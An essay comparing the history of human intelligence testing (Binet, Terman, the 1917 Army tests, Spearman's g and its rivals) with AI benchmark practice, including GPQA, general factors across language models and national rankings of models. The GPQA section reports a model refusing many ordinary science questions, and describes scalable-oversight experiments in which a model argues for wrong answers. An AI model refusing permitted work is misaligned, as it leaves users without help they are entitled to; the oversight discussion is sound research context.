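*The Uses of Intelligence Tests* (1916), the opening chapter of Terman's book, explains what he hoped the scores would achieve. He predicted that tests would soon bring tens of thousands of mildly disabled people under state surveillance, which would curtail "the reproduction of feeble-mindedness" and reduce crime and poverty. As support he cited the Kallikak family, descended from a Revolutionary War soldier. Supposedly, 143 of the 480 descendants of the soldier's affair with a "feeble-minded" tavern girl were also feeble-minded, compared with none of the 496 descendants of his marriage to a respectable woman. The girl had lived more than a century before Binet's test existed, and the two branches differed in upbringing as well as ancestry.

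Elsewhere in the book, Terman wrote that the state should take feeble-minded children into custody by adolescence. His passage on race starts with two brothers of Portuguese descent with IQs of 77 and 78. Terman asserted that such scores were very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families, and suggested that the cause was racial or at least hereditary. He offered no systematic comparison of the groups. He wanted these children in segregated classes, and complained that society could not yet be convinced to stop them from having children. In the same passage, he called for experiments on racial differences and predicted their results.

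All this was in print a year before the US Army began testing recruits.

### A careful inventor and careless heirs?

Binet's American followers did ignore his warnings about forecasts and claims of inborn rank. But the familiar account of a modest French scientist whose warnings went unheeded leaves out quite a lot.

Binet also wrote in 1905 that he was measuring "natural intelligence", and believed he had completely excluded what the child had been taught. But his tests still drew on learned knowledge. Children had to name objects, find rhymes and tell the time, and some Parisian children couldn't say how a poppy resembled blood because they had never seen one. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* classes several of the tests as measures of acquired knowledge. Terman's talk of original endowment therefore had a precedent in the founding paper, even though Binet refused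 there to say whether a particular child's disability was inborn. By 1909 Binet doubted that anyone could usefully separate intelligence from instruction, which is hard to reconcile with his 1905 claim. He also gave "social defence" as one reason for his interest in disabled children, since some of them might grow up to be useless or harmful, but he proposed better teaching rather than the custody that Terman favoured.

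Terman was a more careful technician than Goddard. People whom a court or school might have labelled based on Goddard's version of the test were better off with Terman's Stanford version. Terman also warned against relying on a score without the child's medical, school and family history. He trusted the finding that girls slightly outscored boys up to the age of 13, so he explained the shortage of eminent women mainly by closed professions, marriage and upbringing. But he also trusted the lower scores of poor children, and attributed those to heredity.

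Better standardisation didn't restrain any of this and probably encouraged it, because a score that barely changes between tests looks like a fixed property of the child.

### GPQA, from supervision experiments to rankings

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Guessing would get 25% right. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, and that skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average.

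Rein and colleagues wanted that gap. In a passage quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024), they say the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In such an experiment, a non-expert might question a model about a problem and settle on an answer. The researchers would then compare answers with the experts' key to see how often people get to the truth with the model's help.

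The model's own accuracy became the famous figure, usually on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. By September 2026 the best models answered almost all the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index on September 4 because it was saturated, and it isn't among the nine evaluations that the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists for version 5.0.1 of the index. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page is now an archive, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% and Grok 4.6 third at 94.70%. That difference is about one and a half questions. The standard error of a score near 95% on 198 questions is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the scores can't reliably rank the top three models.

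The gap between the models' 95% on Diamond and the experts' 65% also doesn't show that models are far ahead, because the 65% comes from the full set. Diamond contains only questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly, so those experts score 100% on it by construction.

A rank can also reflect how refusals are handled rather than knowledge of science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 came second on Vals AI's version with 93.18%. The model refused many of the questions, but Vals AI had turned on an optional Anthropic setting that passes refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which supplied roughly 74 of the correct answers. With refusals counted as failures, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. A buyer might reasonably prefer either score, depending on whether they plan to use the fallback, but neither cleanly measures what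 Claude Fable 5 knows.

GPQA resembles Binet's scale in that people took a test built for one purpose and used its convenient score for another. The second use was much less of a stretch for GPQA, though. Counting how many science questions each model gets right is a fair way to compare how well models answer science questions, and it requires no theory of where the ability came from. A low GPQA score also had no consequence comparable to the confinement of people who scored low on Binet's scale.

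Saturation hasn't necessarily ended GPQA's original use. Today's models know far more about these questions than non-experts do, which is the situation Rein and colleagues wanted to study. But a non-expert who accepts every answer from a model that scores 95% will also score 95%, and the model makes only about ten mistakes to catch in the whole Diamond set. Researchers who want to test supervision would now have to make the model argue for wrong answers.

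## Spearman, Thurstone and Thomson on one ability or many

Binet's scale mixed tasks as different as finding rhymes and picturing a cut sheet of paper, and Terman turned the total into a single IQ. Adding such tasks together is easiest to defend if they have something in common, and test scores suggest that they do. People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on almost any other, so nearly all the correlations between tests are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single weighted total typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of cognitive tests. Psychologists disagreed about whether the pattern comes from one ability, several, or a great many.

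### Spearman's two factors

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued for one. In the form the theory later took, a person's score on test i, in standard deviations from the mean, is

xᵢ = aᵢg + sᵢ

Here g is the person's general ability, which stays the same from test to test. The loading aᵢ is how strongly test i depends on g, and sᵢ is the part specific to that test. The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other.

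To get the correlation between tests 1 and 2, multiply the two scores and average over everybody. Every term containing a specific part averages to zero, and g has a variance of 1, so only r₁₂ = a₁a₂ remains. For four tests, it follows that

r₁₂ · r₃₄ = a₁a₂a₃a₄ = r₁₃ · r₂₄

and r₁₄ · r₂₃ comes to the same product. This is the tetrad condition. Because the unknown loadings drop out, anyone with a table of correlations can check it.

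Spearman's best table came from a preparatory school for boys. In it, "English" covered every lesson taught in English, including history, and "pitch" meant telling two nearly identical tones apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
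| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

For the first four subjects, the three products are 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47. Six tests give 45 pairs of products to compare. The products in a pair differ by 0.04 on average and by at most 0.11, for French, English, mathematics and pitch.

In 1904 Spearman relied on a pattern he called a hierarchy, in which the correlations always shrink from left to right and from top to bottom of the full table. This was looser than the tetrad condition, which he had not yet formulated. His correlations nearly fit the pattern, but the correlation for mathematics rises from 0.45 with pitch to 0.51 with music.

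These departures could easily be chance. The pitch results come from the 22 boys who took music lessons, and in a sample that small a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16. But fairly large violations would also have been hard to detect with so few boys.

Spearman based a second argument on data from 24 children at a village school. He had three rankings of their intelligence and three of their sensory discrimination (pitch, light and weight). Two of the intelligence rankings came from older pupils, who ranked the others on common sense (Testa and Brandes, 2024, *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work*). The intelligence rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average, the sensory rankings at 0.25, and the two kinds with each other at 0.38. Spearman's correction for measurement error gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or 1.02, though he printed 1.01. No true correlation can exceed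 1, so he averaged this with estimates from a second method and settled on 1.00. He concluded that "there really exists a something" called general intelligence, and that it coincides with whatever the senses have in common.

### What was wrong with the data

The village data contain a clerical error. The psychologist Raymond Fancher pointed out in 1985 that the ranking for cleverness has two children in sixth place and none in sixteenth. *Spearman's School data*, an online reanalysis, corrects this and recomputes the correlations, which match neither Spearman's figures nor Fancher's. The intelligence rankings, for instance, now correlate at 0.64 on average. But Spearman's formula still gives 1.01 when applied to the recomputed correlations, so the errors didn't create the result.

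Sample size is a worse problem. With 24 children, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.19. If the sensory rankings really correlated at 0.40, the corrected figure would drop from 1.02 to 0.81, and the two abilities would no longer look identical.

Spearman also found exceptions to his theory. Two Latin marks and two French marks had more in common within each language than across the two, and the corrected correlation between the languages was only 0.86. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, gave further cases, such as crossing out every "a" on a page and crossing out every "e". He called whatever such tests share beyond g a group factor. He applied the theory only to tests that were "quite different", and counted tests as quite different for as long as they satisfied the tetrad equation. That makes the theory hard to refute, because a failed tetrad can always be explained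 by saying that two of the tests were too alike. But if group factors turned up everywhere, g plus specific parts would be a poor description of test scores.

### Thurstone and the rotation of factors

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought they did turn up everywhere. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938) he described seven: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. His version of factor analysis allowed each test to load on several factors. With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂, where b is a test's loading on the second factor.

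Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.58, two number tests also correlate at 0.58, and each verbal test correlates with each number test at 0.40. The tetrad condition fails, because 0.58 × 0.58 is 0.34 and 0.40 × 0.40 is 0.16. One factor therefore isn't enough. But at least three different accounts reproduce these correlations exactly, apart from rounding:

| Account | Loadings of verbal tests | Loadings of number tests |
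|---|---|---|
| General ability, plus a contrast between verbal and number | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and −0.30 |
| Two uncorrelated abilities | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.71 |
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.69 | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 |

The reason is easier to see if each test's two loadings are plotted as coordinates on graph paper. The correlations depend only on where the points lie relative to one another and to the origin. Turning the axes, which is called rotation, therefore changes the coordinates but not the correlations. Because the axes can be turned to any angle, there are infinitely many solutions. The first account includes a general ability and the second doesn't, but they fit equally well.

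Thurstone preferred "simple structure", the rotation in which each test loads on as few factors as possible. This is a useful choice because it makes factors easier to name, but that is not evidence that the mind has those parts. In the example, simple structure leads to the third account, in which the two abilities correlate at 0.69. A researcher can then analyse the correlations among the abilities and find a general factor one level up. Revelle credits such hierarchical models with reviving interest in g after Thurstone and others had argued against it.

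John Carroll's survey of factor-analytic studies (1993) developed this into the usual compromise, a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The hierarchy resolves much of the disagreement between Spearman and Thurstone, who were partly describing different levels of the same correlations, but it doesn't explain why there is a general factor at the top.

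### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had already shown that the top level might not need a general ability. *The Theory of General Ability*, a chapter in the textbook he wrote with William Brown, points out that Spearman was right that a general factor would produce the hierarchy, but wrong to take the hierarchy as proof of one.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, built a counterexample from dice. Each "test score" is the total of several dice, and some dice count towards more than one test. Two tests then correlate at

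r = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so they correlated at 5/√420, or 0.24. The ten tests used 145 dice in total. Of these, 109 were used in only one test and the other 36 in two to five tests, so there was nothing resembling a general factor.

Thomson compared the resulting correlations with those from a second design, in which 19 dice counted toward every test. The two sets differed by only 0.016 on average. A study would have needed more than 1,000 examinees to tell the two designs apart, far more than most studies of the time had. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to imitate a class of 36 boys. The results averaged 1.04 on the criterion Spearman was using by then, on which 1 meant a perfect hierarchy.

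Spearman thought the example contrived, as Tredoux (2025) recounts in *A Gaggle of Gs*, and Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random. But a random one works too. Suppose the mind consists of a very large number N of small elements, and test i draws on a random share pᵢ of them. Tests 1 and 2 have about p₁p₂N elements in common, and the dice formula gives

r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

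This has the same form as Spearman's a₁a₂, so every tetrad holds. If four tests draw on 64, 49, 36 and 25% of the elements, their apparent loadings on g are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, although fewer than 3% of the elements are used in all four.

Thomson was careful not to claim that general ability was a fiction. He thought the mathematics left the question entirely open. Spearman replied in 1927 that even if chance produced the hierarchy, his equations would stand, and g might turn out to be the product of many elements. That seems right, but it concedes a lot. On this reading, g is roughly a tally of how many elements a person has in good order, and it no longer explains why anyone solves a problem. (Whether such a tally deserves to be called real is a dispute that Gould took up decades later.)

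The sampling theory also has weaknesses. Tredoux reports that Arthur Jensen found it too vague to refute directly, and that Hans Eysenck thought reaction-time results made it unlikely. Der and Deary's data support Eysenck's objection. Among their 50-year-olds, four-choice reaction time and reasoning correlated at 0.47, ignoring the sign. Even if the reasoning test drew on every element in the mind, √p for the reaction-time task would have to be 0.47, so pressing one of four buttons would use 22% of the elements, which is hard to believe. A defender can answer that some elements matter more than others or enter tests less randomly, but each such change makes the theory harder to refute, which was Jensen's complaint.

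Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another way to do without a common cause, called mutualism. A child's abilities start out unrelated, but each helps the others to grow. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning problems easier to follow, for example, and better reasoning helps the child guess what new words mean. When growth ends, the level of ability i is

xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level it would have reached alone and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. Take two abilities with unrelated K values of equal variance and M = 0.3 in both directions. Their final levels correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.55. If every ability in a larger set helps every other equally, all the correlations come out equal and the tetrad condition holds exactly.

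A general cause, overlapping elements and mutual help can all produce the same table of correlations, but these explanations predict different results when someone intervenes. If a child practises one ability while growing up, mutualism predicts gains in the others, whereas sampling theory predicts gains only on tests that share the practised elements. Psychologists can test this on a small scale, but they can't control what a child practises throughout childhood.

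### General factors in language models

AI researchers now run the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In an early large-scale example, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, published in *Intelligence* in 2024), Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models' scores on 12 tests. The scores on different tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They concluded that the scores reflect achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and do not justify calling the models intelligent.

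Later studies mostly agree that one dimension dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores published by Artificial Analysis. So did *One Capability or Many*, which counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation on the first dimension |
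|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many* | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These figures are higher than the 40 to 60% usual for people, but they don't show that models are more "general". The pools range from weak models to very strong ones, and pooling groups of unequal ability inflates correlations.

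*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors rather than one across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which are large enough to keep. Parallel analysis, a strict rule, keeps only factors larger than random data of the same size would produce. It kept one factor in both studies based on Artificial Analysis scores. A looser rule kept eight in a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

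Group factors have reappeared as well. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one general factor, but two benchmarks stayed correlated after the analysis had allowed for it, the same problem Spearman had with Latin and French. The two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test that includes mathematics.

Thurstone's problem has also returned in AI evaluation. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, a single general factor (g) scored 0.06. Three richer structures tied at 0.05: separate but correlated abilities, a hierarchy with g on top, and g plus one independent factor per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues preferred the last of these, partly because it also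 predicted held-out answers well. But some flexible structures still fit well after the researchers randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that benchmark names such as "reasoning" correspond to separate abilities.

The choice matters most at the top of a leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by their general factor, adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it was tuned. About 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

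One number may discard useful information even when the strict rule keeps only one factor. *One Capability or Many* tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of paid or multi-step work, a simple average of the others predicted 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted 81%. The gain disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though those fitted worse overall. Whether a gain of 4 percentage points is useful depends on how close the competing models are.

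### Are scale, data and model generation enough?

Model size explains part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Tests correlated with each other at 0.73. If size affects scores only through the general factor, size alone would make two tests correlate at 0.6² × 0.73, or about 0.26, a little over a third of the observed correlation. When Kearns removed the fitted effect of size from a different set of scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

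Mixing generations of models also explains part of it. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend with release date, the first dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. In *One Capability or Many*, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its size is very uncertain.

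Krakauer also reports that the general factor is weakening. It accounts for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The second group contains only four models, so the first dimension must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated. The decline could be real, since developers have begun to specialise, but four models are too few to establish it.

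Neither size nor release date accounts for the whole pattern, but both are crude measures of how much effort went into a model. Two models of the same size, released in the same week, can differ greatly in the quality of their training text and in their later tuning. Some of the remaining correlation probably reflects these differences.

Training data is a subtler explanation. Models differ in how much text they have learned from and how good it was, and these differences can produce a correlation. Text that every model has read in the same way can't, because it doesn't make the models differ. A developer who gathers more and cleaner text usually gets more law, chemistry and computer code, so scores in all three rise together, even if the model's knowledge of each is quite separate. This is close to Thomson's theory, and it is more plausible for language models than it was for people, because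 a training set really is an enormous collection of small pieces. Many of the open models that Hardy and colleagues analysed also derive from a few originals, which adds to the problem.

Scale, training effort and the joint growth of training data together look sufficient to produce a general factor of roughly the observed size, although none of these studies tested this by varying the data. The correlations neither require an additional general reasoning ability nor rule one out.

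An AI developer can run an experiment on models that Spearman and Thomson could not run on people. The developer could train several small models identically, except that half are trained without mathematics, and then test them all on mathematics, law and chemistry. If the models trained without mathematics also score lower on law and chemistry, learning mathematics was helping elsewhere, as mutualism would predict. If they score lower only on mathematics, Thomson's separate elements look like the better account. The developer would need to repeat the training runs enough times to average out random variation, and to replace the mathematics with other text of equal length and quality.

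## The US Army tests of 1917 and 1918 and the claims drawn from them

Terman's version of Binet's scale needed a trained examiner for every child, which was far too slow for an army. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, a Harvard psychologist and president of the American Psychological Association, formed a committee that included Terman to write tests that hundreds of recruits could take at once. According to Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*, Yerkes, Goddard and their colleagues were at Goddard's school in Vineland from May to July. By early 1919, about 1.7 million men had taken the tests.

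### Alpha and Beta

Men who could read English took Army Alpha, which had eight written subtests. ASVAB's *Army Alpha*, a page about the forerunners of today's military entrance test, gives sample items:

- Continue the series 18, 14, 17, 13, 16, 12. (The answer is 15, 11.)
- Shoe is to foot as hat is to: kitten, head, knife, penny.
- Denim is a: dance, food, fabric, drink.

The denim item obviously favours people who grew up in America. The pace was also fierce, with three minutes for 40 analogies.

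Everyone else took Army Beta, which needed no reading. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes its seven subtests. Men traced a path through mazes, counted the cubes in a drawing, continued patterns of X's and O's, replaced digits with symbols using a key, checked whether pairs of numbers matched, drew the missing part of a picture, such as the mouth on a face, and showed how shapes fit together into a square. Each subtest lasted between 1 minute 45 seconds and 3 minutes. Examiners explained the tasks mostly in mime.

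Clerks added up the points and converted the total to a letter from A to D−. On Alpha, 135 or more points out of 212 earned an A, and fewer than 15 earned a D−.

The rule for who took which test varied from camp to camp. Most camps asked whether a man could read a newspaper and write a letter home, and some also required a certain number of years at school. In 1918, 483,469 men took Beta, about 30% of those tested. Men who failed Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and men who failed Beta were supposed to be tested individually by a psychologist. Many were never retested because the camps had too few rooms and examiners. Some men took the tests sitting on the floor of mess halls or storage buildings.

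### What the army did with the scores

The army made little use of the scores. Some officers ignored them, and others used them to spread high and low scorers evenly across units. According to Warne and colleagues, 0.50% of the men tested were discharged after individual examination, 0.64% went to units that mostly did manual labour, and 0.61% went to battalions that prepared men with moderate disabilities for regular duty. In total, this was about one man in 57. Nobody was discharged on a test score alone, though a low score could block a promotion.

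Warne and colleagues also report that every camp commander whose opinion the army's psychologists published thought the results valuable. This praise is weaker than it looks, because the psychologists were reporting on their own programme and, by the same account, some commanders had been apathetic or hostile to it.

### A nation of thirteen-year-olds

The scores had their greatest effect after the war. About a thousand soldiers had taken Alpha, Beta and Terman's individual test, the Stanford-Binet. The psychologists used these soldiers' results to match army scores to mental ages, then converted the scores of men who had taken only Alpha or only Beta. By this method, white recruits had an average mental age of 13.08 years.

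Terman had set the average adult's mental age at 16, using only a few small and unusual groups. The far larger army sample averaged 13, so the natural conclusion was that 16 had been too high. Instead, popular writers told Americans that they had the minds of children. The usual definition of feeble-minded included any adult with a mental age of 12 or less. Nearly half of the white recruits fit this definition, although most had been earning a living before the army called them up.

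The journalist Walter Lippmann rebutted this claim in a series of articles in the *New Republic* in 1922. He pointed out that the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult, and compared the claim to saying that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long.

The mental age of 13 could reflect how much schooling recruits had. Mental ages came from children's scores, and adults may well do no better on school-like tasks than children who practise them every day. By the army's count, the median white recruit born in the United States had about seven years of schooling, and a child who starts school at six and completes seven grades is 13. The match may be a coincidence. But if 13 meant that recruits did about as well on paper tests as children with the same amount of schooling, it was no evidence that their minds had stopped growing.

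Lippmann accepted that tests might help to sort recruits or pupils. He mainly objected to the claim that a test lasting less than an hour could measure a fixed, inherited capacity. Terman replied in December of that year, mostly with sarcasm, and had no evidence that could settle the matter.

The army psychologists were inconsistent about whether their tests measured innate intelligence. Warne and colleagues found the phrase "innate intelligence" only twice in the 890-page official report, and neither passage claims that the tests measured it. But the psychologists made that claim three times in a shorter book they published in 1920.

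### Was Beta a bad test?

Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) made Beta notorious. Gould thought most of the men who took it must have been confused or terrified, and he called it ludicrous to believe that the test measured anything deserving the name of intelligence. He gave the test to 53 Harvard students, and only 12 finished the digit-symbol subtest in time.

Warne and colleagues checked this account against the official report, then gave Beta to 205 students at a university that admits almost anyone. They said they had a low opinion of Gould's book and had therefore registered most of their analyses before running them.

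They found real errors in Gould's account. Gould attributed a complaint about an overcrowded test room to the chief tester at Camp Hancock, but it came from one of 14 officers there who gave reports, none of whom did any testing. The other 13 reports were favourable. Gould also left out that the psychologists had tried the instructions on recruits at several camps, and that examiners could explain them in Italian, Russian or other languages. The time limits were short because, with more time, the test was too easy to separate the men properly.

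The correction goes too far on other points. Gould wrote that many Beta examinees were recent immigrants who spoke no English. Warne and colleagues object that men with less than five years in the country made up only 10 to 12% of Beta examinees, and that some of these men probably spoke English. But 10% is still about 48,000 men.

It is harder to settle whether Gould was right to take the zero scores as a sign that men hadn't understood what to do. The published share of men scoring zero ranged from 0.6% on picture completion to 9.7% on fitting shapes into a square. Those figures come from men who could read well enough to take Alpha too, so they probably understate the share among the men Beta was designed for. Of all Beta examinees, 4.0% scored below 10 out of 118, so few can have misunderstood every subtest, but a man could misunderstand two or three and still score well above 10.

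The best evidence that Beta measured something like intelligence is that its scores correlated 0.81 with Alpha and 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet. The correlations would not be this high if the men had been confused and guessing at the instructions. But the figures come from men who could take all three tests.

Warne and colleagues also put weight on their finding that a single factor fits all seven subtests, both in their students and in two samples of recruits. This is less telling. If some men had never held a pencil or raced a clock, their scores would have suffered on every subtest, and that would also look like a single factor. One of their supporting arguments rests on what must be a misprint. For the students, they give the maze and X-O subtests loadings of 0.84 and 0.94 on the single factor, which would make the two correlate at 0.84 × 0.94, or 0.79. The correlation they report is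 0.13. The printed loadings look like the shares of variance that the factor leaves unexplained. (The recruits' loadings don't have this problem.)

Among the students, Beta correlated at 0.38 with self-reported scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, and at 0.14 with self-reported grades. Its reliability was poor, at 0.49.

Beta was probably a decent rough test of individual recruits, and Gould was unfair to it. But this defence does much less to support the averages. Warne and colleagues concede that the uneven literacy screening makes comparisons between camps, or between Alpha and Beta, shaky at best. Gould also complained that the statisticians gave negative values to men who scored zero. Warne and colleagues reply that this happened only in the tables that put the different tests on one scale, so no individual received a negative score. That is true, but the average mental ages depended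 on that common scale.

### Brigham's ranking of nations

In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the psychologist Carl Brigham used those averages to rank recruits by country of birth. Men from England, Scotland and Holland came near the top, and men from Russia, Italy and Poland near the bottom. He explained the order by the supposed share of "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood in each country, and concluded that American intelligence was declining and that immigration should become highly selective. In the foreword, Yerkes vouched for the book as fact rather than opinion and warned of "the menace of race deterioration". Yet in an article the same year, he cautioned against ranking national groups.

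In the army data, immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, and those who had been there for about twenty years did as well as men born there. Understanding Race's *Yerkes Intelligence Test* gives the simpler explanation, that scores tended to reflect time in the country and familiarity with its culture. Brigham inferred instead that each wave of immigrants had been innately less intelligent than the last. The averages alone can't rule this out, because people who arrived in 1897 and in 1915 differed in more than their time in America. But Brigham had no independent evidence of a decline, and a test with questions about denim would favor longer residents even without one.

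Schooling points the same way. Warne and colleagues report that among white men with a fourth-grade education, immigrants slightly outscored the native-born on both tests. With an eighth-grade education, they were 1.9 points behind on Beta, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Warne and colleagues use this to show that immigrants understood the instructions. It is also bad news for Brigham, because most of the gap he wanted to explain by blood disappears among men with equal schooling. (A hereditarian could answer that abler people stay at school longer, so that matching on schooling hides a real difference. In 1917, though, how long someone stayed at school depended heavily on where they grew up and whether their family needed the wages.)

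In 1930 Brigham withdrew the study, writing that it was "without foundation". He had come to accept that the subtests measured different abilities, so nobody should have added them into one score, let alone merged Alpha and Beta into a common scale. He also accepted that a test in English was no basis for comparing people who had grown up speaking other languages.

### The Immigration Act of 1924

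Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924 long before the retraction. The Act set national quotas using the census of 1890, taken before most of the immigration from Italy, Poland and Russia. Gould and the psychologist Leon Kamin argued that the army results had helped to bring about the Act. The timing fits their argument, and the Act cut immigration from the countries at the bottom of Brigham's list.

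Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the legislative record in 1983. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), they report that the Act doesn't mention intelligence testing, and that test results came up only once in over 600 pages of floor debate, when speakers criticised them and nobody defended them. Congress called none of the leading testers to testify. They also corrected the common claim that Goddard had found most Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants to be feeble-minded. Goddard had deliberately picked a low-scoring group, and said explicitly that his results didn't show what percentage of immigrants in general were feeble-minded.

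A floor debate doesn't record everything that legislators have read or heard, so we can't rule out that the army tests influenced the general mood. But Congress had already imposed quotas by nationality in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, and much of the public wanted the later law anyway, so its passage didn't depend on the tests. The tests seem to have made the restrictionists' case more respectable without winning them their majority.

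### Into schools and colleges

The tests had a clearer effect on education. Group tests were cheap, a clerk could score them with a stencil, and they were now reputed to have helped win the war. In 1920 Yerkes, Terman and others adapted the army's methods into the National Intelligence Tests for schoolchildren, and schools bought hundreds of thousands of copies. In 1926 American colleges began using the Scholastic Aptitude Test, or SAT, written by a committee under Brigham. By 1924, according to the psychologist Fred Kuhlman, quoted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores*, intelligence tests were deciding "the fate of thousands of human beings every year". The army had offered some of its lowest scorers an individual examination, but schools could easily skip that step.

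### Ranking countries by their AI models

People are again comparing nations by composite test scores, this time using the scores of AI models. The strongest public models are American and closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. So people often treat the lag between open and closed models as a measure of how far China is behind the United States. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat a leading American model in a popular ranking. Axios then presented this as a national result in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

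Ranking AI models doesn't wrong anyone the way ranking peoples did. Brigham told Italians and Poles that they were inferior by birth and wanted most of them kept out of the United States. A low score for a Chinese model implies nothing about Chinese people, and its developer can release a better one next month. Both kinds of ranking have the same statistical problem, because whoever chooses and weights the tests can change the result.

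The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran into this with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reports that on the tests its developer had chosen, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, the lag was about eight months. CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from. Averaged within each domain, they compare with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as follows:

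| Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Natural sciences | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| Software engineering | 59.0% | 69.5% |
| Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% |

The Chinese model leads by 89.2 to 87.6 on an index of only mathematics and science, but trails by 63.1 to 70.7 on an index of all five domains. CAISI is an American agency grading a Chinese product, which is a reason for caution, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also gave every domain equal weight, which is defensible, though a buyer who only needs help with mathematics would have no reason to agree with that choice.

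Task length matters even within one field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model four months behind the frontier on short tasks that each need a specific skill, and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

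Whether the questions are public matters too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Contamination could explain the difference, or developers could be tuning their models to well-known tests. The private benchmarks may also test different skills, which is hard to rule out with only eight of them.

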